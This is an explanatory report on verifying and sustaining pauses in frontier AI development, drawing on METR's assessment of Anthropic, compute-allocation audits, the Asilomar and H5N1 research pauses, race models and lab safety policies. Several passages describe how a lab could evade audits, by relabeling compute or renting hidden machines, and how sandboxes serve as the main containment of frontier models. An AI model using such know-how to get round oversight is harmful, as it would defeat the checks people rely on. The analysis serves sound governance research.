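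Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Apollo wants labs to make specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. The same approach would suit pauses. "We have slowed down" is nearly impossible to disprove, but an evaluator with the right records could check a claim such as "no model trained since November 1 has written code for our training runs".

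### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check of a lab's pace so far is the one METR published on November 5. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and so how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the check in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, starting on August 12, a month before Amodei's public commitment. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

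Its central estimate, a doubling of the pace, covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. The main public evidence is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

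METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure Tadepalli disputes. It was much less certain of that figure than it was that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and what might hold research back. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause of the continued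 acceleration are also missing. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hasn't seen the full version.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, since a public guide to faster training would work against any slowdown. But a company could give the same reason for removing something that merely embarrassed it. METR's main protection was its right to tell readers that Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether the missing evidence mattered. METR acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticizes redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

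The conclusion was not awkward for Anthropic, because Amodei had already said that AI was speeding up dramatically. METR's independence shows more clearly in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. When METR (2026) reviewed the February report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

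The August report is a better example of what readers miss. Its public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the company exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and readers of the public version could not tell how close the company was to that threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July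 was low but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This kind of assessment would still be a poor way to verify a slowdown. If Anthropic had cut its rate of progress by a fifth, the index would have risen 1.5 times as fast as before October 2025, instead of 1.9 times. That 1.5 would still lie inside METR's original confidence interval. Anthropic has delayed its training run by six weeks, and the assessment took nearly twice that long. Evaluators are more likely to detect a slowdown by checking research inputs such as compute. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

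### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do on their own, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a lab allocates its compute. The company gave a snapshot of its own figures and said embedded evaluators would monitor measurements like these.

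AI's share of the research is the closest of these to what people fear about recursive self-improvement, but it is hard to measure. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the worry as a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that leads, for example by choosing the direction of research. Measuring that shift requires judging which decisions were important and who really made them, and counting output doesn't settle either question. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had at least doubled what a researcher could get done, though some colleagues disagreed. Cotra later estimated that AI might be speeding up researchers' work tenfold, and Anthropic's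 staff informally estimated about twelvefold.

The figures on oversight are more useful for deciding whether a lab is ready to resume work than for checking that it stopped. A lab could supervise its agents excellently and still be racing, or pause its training while supervising the remaining agents badly.

Compute allocation is the least informative measure of what a model can do or whether it is safe, but chips are physical objects that an auditor can count. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can add up chip-hours without assessing how creative a model is, although sorting those hours by purpose still takes judgment.

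### Accounting for every chip

Larsen and Dean's proposal, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures, is the most detailed plan for doing this. It has four steps.

**Logging.** For each job, the lab records who ran it, how long it took, and the chips and model or data it used. In one research job in Larsen and Dean's sample log, an employee used 96,000 chip-hours to run a training script on a dataset labeled "web-mix". For work inside the lab and for customers, the log also records whether the output is used in later training.

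Once all chip time is in a common unit, AI and human reviewers classify the jobs. Capabilities research includes training stronger models, experimenting with algorithms, preparing data, and running existing models to help with any of these. The lab also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, including spare machines and new ones it hasn't started using.

**Publication.** The lab publishes the share of compute that went to each purpose. Larsen and Dean give this example of a lab before and after it slows down:

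| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 2% before, and 1% after, is customer use that the lab later trains on. Larsen and Dean add this to capabilities research, for totals of 66% and 20%. The lab keeps all its chips and cuts the compute for capabilities research itself by about 70%. (The year's delay they estimate is for a slightly stricter cap of 15%.)

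An independent auditor checks the published figures against the lab's records. The auditor could start by checking that the lab's log accounts for all its chip-hours. A lab with a million chips has 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if its log adds up to only 650 million, including idle time, nearly a tenth of its computing is missing from the log. The auditor could then pick jobs at random, read the code, and ask the people who ran them what they were for. Power readings would help expose work on chips that the lab had reported as idle.

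The second step is the hardest to audit. Training a model to find mistakes in other models' code makes it a useful monitor, but may also make it a better programmer, so the training would count as capabilities research under Larsen and Dean's broad definition. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also favor a broad definition. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they exempt only narrowly defined safety and product work. They would consider dropping these exemptions if it proved too hard to judge what qualifies.

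Large-scale relabeling would at least be noticeable. If the lab in the example relabeled a quarter of its capabilities research as safety work, its "other research" would rise from 4% to 20%, and an auditor would ask why.

Larsen and Dean say the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a lab under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra safeguards. If that means six percentage points of all the lab's compute, a lab that reported using 19% for capabilities research might really be using 25%. Outsiders could still be sure it had made a large cut from 64%, but they couldn't confirm a cut from 64% to 60%.

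Auditing also depends on the lab sharing its records. Researchers are developing tools to verify what chips are running with less need for trust, but *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that these aren't ready to use. Countries that agreed to pause training today would probably have to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites. A lab that pauses voluntarily can instead keep its data centers running and open its logs to an auditor, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the lab had rented other computers under another company's name.

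## Did voluntary pauses in biology hold, and why?

Biologists have twice agreed to stop certain experiments. In 1974 molecular biologists put off some kinds of genetic engineering, and in 2012 flu researchers stopped trying to make a deadly bird flu more contagious. Both pauses held without auditors. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asks whether AI leaders could follow the geneticists' example, and describes an AI slowdown as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Biologists faced the same problem, but in easier conditions.

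### How one laboratory's pause became everyone's

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria could spread a cancer gene among people. Mertz gave up the experiment, and Berg suspended that line of work.

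Berg's laboratory made this first pause alone and lost its lead as a result. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz and a colleague found an easy way to join DNA in 1972. Mertz could have been the first person to clone a gene (get bacteria to copy it), but she destroyed the joined molecules because of the hazard. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used the same technique on bacterial DNA. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to clone frog DNA. Berg learned of this only afterward and was upset.

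In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and settled some of the open questions. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, and for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

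Many laboratories could have broken the pause, because the technique was simple and the letter provided for no inspections. Europeans had a further reason to break it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) found that some suspected the Americans of running a "closed shop", continuing to explore their early results while a moratorium stopped everyone else from catching up. Berg responded by bringing Europeans into the decision. He recruited the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner to help organize the meeting, and almost a third of the attendees came from outside the United States.

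Many scientists protested, but the moratorium "was universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody could have been certain of that without inspections. But academic scientists work largely for credit, which would have been hard to claim for an experiment they had promised not to do.

### What the Asilomar conference decided

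About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead, provided containment matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory. The riskiest permitted ones needed air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Scientists should still defer three kinds of experiment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make harmful products.

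The participants' best idea was to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, which they thought could make the work many orders of magnitude safer. These bacteria weren't ready yet, so most experiments with animal viruses, one of the two types of experiment in the original letter, had to wait. This may be why *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) dates the end of the moratorium to 1976, when the NIH issued official guidelines.

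The pause led to rules much sooner than it led to knowledge of the risks. Berg and colleagues wrote that scientists knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less about whether the added DNA would help them survive. In 1976, European scientists set out to measure one of the main risks by testing whether DNA from a mouse tumor virus was still infectious after they joined it to bacterial DNA. By 1980 they had found that none of the combinations was as infectious as the virus's own DNA.

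The NIH had already loosened its rules in December 1978, after virologists concluded at a workshop that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than working with the virus itself. Competition also mattered. A year earlier, a European representative had told an NIH hearing that European laboratories were doing studies that the American rules effectively barred.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues for regulating AI, uses Asilomar as evidence that strict controls need not hold back science. It quotes Berg's 2008 recollection that, of the countless recombinant DNA experiments since the conference, "none has been a hazard to public health". That is a good record for the controls, but it can't show that the pause prevented a disaster, because the record would look the same if the experiments had never been very dangerous.

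### The patent and the people left out

At Asilomar, the scientists noted that recombinant DNA had no practical use yet. But Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause, with Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity about it would derail the discussion of safety. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines came out.

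Some scientists began to take the rules less seriously once the race to clone the insulin gene was on. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin DNA using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the scientists discovered the breach on February 4 but kept working with the clones, which they eventually destroyed. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech got around the rules legally by having chemists build an insulin gene from scratch. The guidelines were strictest about natural DNA from higher organisms, which might contain unknown viral genes, so using a synthetic gene probably reduced the danger as well as the paperwork.

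Historians also criticize Asilomar's guest list and agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but did not after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research.

This narrowness may have been necessary. One of the few nonscientists at Asilomar brought many of its leaders back 25 years later. He recalled in an article, excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that they agreed the conference had succeeded only because its organizers kept to questions of safety. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that attendees at the reunion also concluded that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology,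 partly because commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists to regulate themselves.

Blue and Hogan think the Future of Life Institute repeated Asilomar's mistakes when it held an invitation-only conference there in 2017 to write principles for AI. They argue that such meetings let the people who build a technology decide which risks count. The criticism applies more to those voluntary principles than to the institute's 2023 letter, whose signers asked governments to step in if the labs didn't pause.

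### Sixty days that became a year

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. That year two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported making altered viruses that spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. A US advisory board urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the papers.

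On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in a letter, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (2012). They agreed not to do any research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or any experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the NIH, which had funded both studies, and other US agencies promised to abide by the pause. Fouchier acknowledged that the researchers had worried that the government might stop the work.

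A laboratory whose scientists hadn't signed could have repeated the experiments. The pause covered research but not publication, so this became easier while it was in effect. The advisory board reversed its recommendation in March, and both papers had appeared in full by June.

Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, had warned at the start that 60 days was too short to work out an international plan. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing the pause until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work. The researchers agreed, so the pause no longer had a fixed end date.

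By October 2012, three of the scientists who had joined the pause wanted to end it. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued that scientists should resume wherever their own government had approved the work, because waiting for every country was unreasonable. Dutch advisers had decided the existing precautions at Fouchier's laboratory were still adequate, Canada required the highest level of containment, and the United States was still deciding.

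Forty scientists ended the pause on these terms on January 23, 2013. Kawaoka had to keep waiting for American rules, but Fouchier planned within weeks to restart the part of his work that the NIH didn't fund, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because no one independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. A *Nature* editorial also regretted the lack of an independent analysis, but said the year had brought better explanations of safety precautions and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits.

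The pause taught scientists little about the virus, and they hadn't intended it to. *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) says the pause was meant to allow time to explain the benefits of the research, describe the precautions, and let governments review their policies. Three of the researchers had argued in October that they couldn't fully assess the danger without doing more of the experiments they had stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar difficulty in 2026, when their pauses interrupted some tests of their most capable models.

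### A pause that the government imposed

In 2014 US government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and accidentally contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. These incidents showed that even leading laboratories could make serious mistakes, though none involved making a virus more dangerous. On October 17 the government paused federal funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

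According to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), the government then commissioned the kind of outside risk-benefit analysis that critics had found lacking in 2013, held two public symposia through the National Academies, and asked its advisory board for recommendations. Agency heads could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years, once the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had a new procedure for reviewing such projects (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). HHS later reported that it had reviewed three projects under the procedure, two of which the pause had affected.

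The government's pause was more thorough than the researchers' voluntary pause in 2012 and lasted three times as long. But it applied only to work that the government funded, while the voluntary pause covered all of the signers' work, whoever paid for it. Epstein points out that the rules that followed the government's pause have the same gap, and that covering private research would take new regulations or a new law.

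### How far the comparison with AI goes

A pause should be easier in AI in one respect, because only a few companies can train frontier models, whereas in 1974 any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory would soon have been able to splice DNA. But eleven signatures were enough to start the 1974 pause because the biologists who signed were the people who would have done the experiments. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for an AI pause had far more signers, but hardly any of them could stop a training run.

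The biologists also depended on the same funders. The NIH could stop paying for the work, which kept Kawaoka idle in 2013 while Fouchier prepared to restart with other money. AI labs get their money from investors and customers who mostly want them to move faster. Some labs share chip suppliers, but a supplier earns more when the labs expand.

The comparison with AI is weakest on profit. Molecular biologists had nothing to sell in 1974, though by 1977 the prospect of selling insulin was already straining the rules. AI labs have been competing for customers throughout their pauses. A short training delay does them little harm, but a long one could lose them the market. Scientists also compete for discoveries, as Berg's laboratory learned when it stopped alone. A pause that covered everyone did much less damage to anyone's competitive position.

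The biologists also knew exactly what they were giving up, because a scientist can tell before starting whether an experiment links animal virus DNA to bacterial DNA. Other biology research is harder to define. Epstein writes that the ambiguity of "gain-of-function", the usual name for the flu research, complicated American policy for a decade. In AI, a large pretraining run is about as easy to recognize as the 1974 experiments, but an idea for making training more efficient may look like ordinary programming. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept limits on research. The treaty would also have to prohibit some research that improves AI without using more compute, which is a much harder category to define.

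A narrow pause also required little sacrifice, since biologists had plenty of other work. Mertz went on studying the same tumor virus by other means. Genentech switched to artificial genes, which avoided the unknown viral DNA that had worried people. AI labs can also switch, for instance from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but the new work may bring back the danger in another form.

After Asilomar, biologists could resume most of their work because they had a plausible way to contain it. They could use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the lab, so an escape would be fairly safe. Nobody has made a frontier model that is useful inside a lab's sandbox but stops working on anyone else's computer. AI labs rely mainly on the sandbox itself, which is more like the air locks and filters recommended at Asilomar than the weakened bacteria.

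AI labs can copy the biologists' rules for resuming work more easily than the biologists' other advantages. The 1974 signers tied their pause to a meeting, and the flu researchers eventually tied theirs to decisions by national authorities. Neither group got a fully independent judgment, since scientists in the field advised the authorities and dominated the meetings. But Kawaoka couldn't restart his work just because he thought it was safe, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to end its September halt.

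## Will a lab keep its promise to pause when rivals carry on?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 while their rivals carried on, but the pauses were short and the labs gave up fairly little. As far as outsiders know, no lab has yet had to choose between keeping a promise to pause and keeping its lead. The best evidence about what a lab would do then comes from theoretical work on races and from a promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in 2026.

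### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

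A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. In these terms, a lab that pauses to make its model safer chooses a higher safety level, *s*, and accepts a lower score.

Suppose there are two labs, A with a capability of 0.8 and B with 0.6, and that µ and *e* are both 1. The table gives the Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither lab can do better by changing only its own choice. A wins in every case, but how safely it wins depends on what the labs know. (*n* is the number of labs, and safety can't go above 1.)

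| What the labs know | Winner's safety level | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both capabilities | Lead ÷ *e* | 0.2 | 80% |
| Only their own capability | *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) | 0.4 | 60% |
| Neither capability | µ ÷ *en* | 0.5 | 50% |

When both labs know everything, A knows that B could score 0.6 by dropping all its precautions. A can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving B a chance to overtake it. A lab in this position takes as much safety as its lead allows, and no more.

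Less enmity lets A be safer. If *e* falls to 0.5, A can double its safety to 0.4. To overtake A, B would then have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If B stays behind, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2 on average, so B gains nothing by overtaking.

More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible capabilities, with µ and *e* still at 1, two labs that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, have a 50% chance of disaster, and five have an 80% chance. If every lab knows every lab's capability, the figures are 67% and 83%. More competitors can lower the risk when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and labs know only their own capability, because then only weak labs take risks, and the strongest of many labs is rarely weak.

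Some of this fits the labs of 2026. They can test each other's released AI systems, so they know roughly how close their rivals are, and safety work takes time and staff. But in the model the race ends when one lab wins, whereas real labs release one system after another and can earn billions from second place. A lab that is behind can also cause a disaster, while the model allows only the winner to cause one.

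The result about information is also limited to information about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues didn't study what happens when teams can see each other's precautions. If an evaluator reports that a lab is improving twice as fast as before, the lab's rivals may hurry. A report that the lab has really paused could have the opposite effect.

### When cheating would pay

Since real labs compete for years, they can also punish each other for breaking an agreement. A toy calculation shows when this is enough. Suppose a month in which both labs hold back is worth 3 to each, a month in which both race is worth 1, and a month of racing while the other holds back is worth 5. If one lab cheats, the other finds out after *k* months and then races for good. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

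δ^*k* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

where δ is how much a lab values next month compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, the agreement holds as long as the labs can detect cheating within six months. If δ is 0.7, they have to detect it within one.

A lab that thinks the race is nearly over will give less weight to the future, since there may be no later chance to punish a lab that breaks its promise. Promises to pause are therefore likely to weaken just as models approach the most dangerous levels, unless outsiders can quickly check whether labs are keeping them.

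### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that its system of capability levels and required protections "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception for rivals, and the exception grew over time. GovAI found that the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026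 policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It kept some commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Its main reason for dropping the promise was that the risk to the world depends on every developer. If one lab paused while others continued, Anthropic argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not yet happened. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

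Anthropic's other reasons had less to do with rivals. Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. The company explained that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company couldn't put in place some of the protections it might have needed. The research organization RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

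GovAI also reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger a pause. This problem would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors, so the company might have rewritten its policy anyway, though perhaps without giving up the pause.

According to Mowshowitz, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Others disagreed about what the company had promised. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's post, quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said developers would delay their models "if needed". The reader thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

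GovAI saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. GovAI preferred the third, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But it also pointed out that a real pause would have been a costly signal that the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. A company that admits in a report that risks are too high, but releases its model anyway, is unlikely to have the same effect.

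The exception already covered the case that worried people most, in which a careless rival is close behind. The new policy mainly made it obvious that Anthropic had never firmly promised to stop in that case.

### What the policies now say about rivals

Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

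| Situation | What Anthropic promised in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors at this level have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
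| A careless competitor is close behind | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from what the policy leaves out, and it describes the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, because the gaps between labs are so small. The first row is almost the same as the rule for the leader in the race model, which uses up its lead on safety and then stops. To use either of the first two rows, Anthropic needs strong evidence about models its rivals haven't released. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks others are creating, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, which makes that justification a little harder to use.

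Other labs have similar clauses. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year is vaguer. The company said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

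OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because it depends on an actual release and the company can't use it quietly. A rule that depends on what a rival is "on track" to do gives a lab much more freedom, because some rival will nearly always fit that description.

### Revenue, shareholders and staff

How much a pause costs a lab depends on what it stops. Customers barely notice a late training run, because the existing models stay on sale. If the lab holds back a release, it loses sales from the day the new model would have come out. Anthropic's open-ended hold on new frontier models may therefore be harder to keep up than its training delay, particularly if a competitor launches something better in the meantime.

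Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. That was easier when the company was private. Since November, it has had public shareholders, who will see any lost revenue in its results. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit, but they aren't obliged to pause. Investors didn't punish the company for its six-week delay, but they had little reason to, since the delay didn't affect its products.

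Amodei thinks competition can also reward restraint. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. When they accept an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

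This is Amodei's own account of his recruiting, and he gives no figures. But good safety practices have spread between labs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and on the day Amodei announced Anthropic's embedded evaluators, Altman promised to match them. These measures are a small burden compared with a long pause. A candidate who admires a lab's evaluators may be less willing to join a lab that has stopped building new models for a year.

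Amodei also concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead. A lab that pauses long enough to lose the lead would lose some of its influence over rivals. Imitation can also make labs less careful. GovAI worried that other companies, many of which had modeled their policies on Anthropic's, would use Anthropic's February change as an excuse to weaken their own.

In July 2026, employees put more direct pressure on their companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* described a letter whose signers included engineers and executives at the leading labs. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their number later passed 1,200, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.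 Notebookcheck reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized the letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic then backed it as companies.

The signers wanted a way for everyone to slow down together and prove it, and didn't ask their own employers to stop anything. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Leo Gao, said the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". If over a thousand people inside the labs thought it was too much to ask one lab to pause alone, it would be unwise to count on a lab doing so.

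### Pausing together

Anthropic had made a conditional offer of its own in June, writing that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It was the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

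The most detailed plan for such a pause is older. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that starts with a failed test:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
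3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

If this scheme had been in force in August 2026, OpenAI's finding that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra might have obliged Google and Anthropic to stop work too. The labs would first have had to agree on whether their models were "similar" and whether an inconclusive test counted as a failure. Alaga and Schuett leave both questions open. They also warn that if labs use different auditors, one that is behind might abuse the scheme by triggering a pause so that it can catch up.

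They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) assesses how each would fare under US competition law.

| Version | Who enforces it | Who decides when to resume | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each lab | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The labs, through contractual penalties | The labs together | High |
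| Mutual auditor | One auditor with a contract with each lab | The auditor | Lower than for an agreement, but real |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Mostly disappears |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, because money, prestige and national interest may outweigh public pressure. A contract is better, but a lab could still break it and pay the penalty. If the penalty were $1 billion and leaving the pause early were worth $3 billion, only the damage to its reputation would hold the lab back. Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor is the most promising compromise between what would be good for society and what labs might accept. But labs would have to trust one organization with a decision that could cost them billions of dollars.

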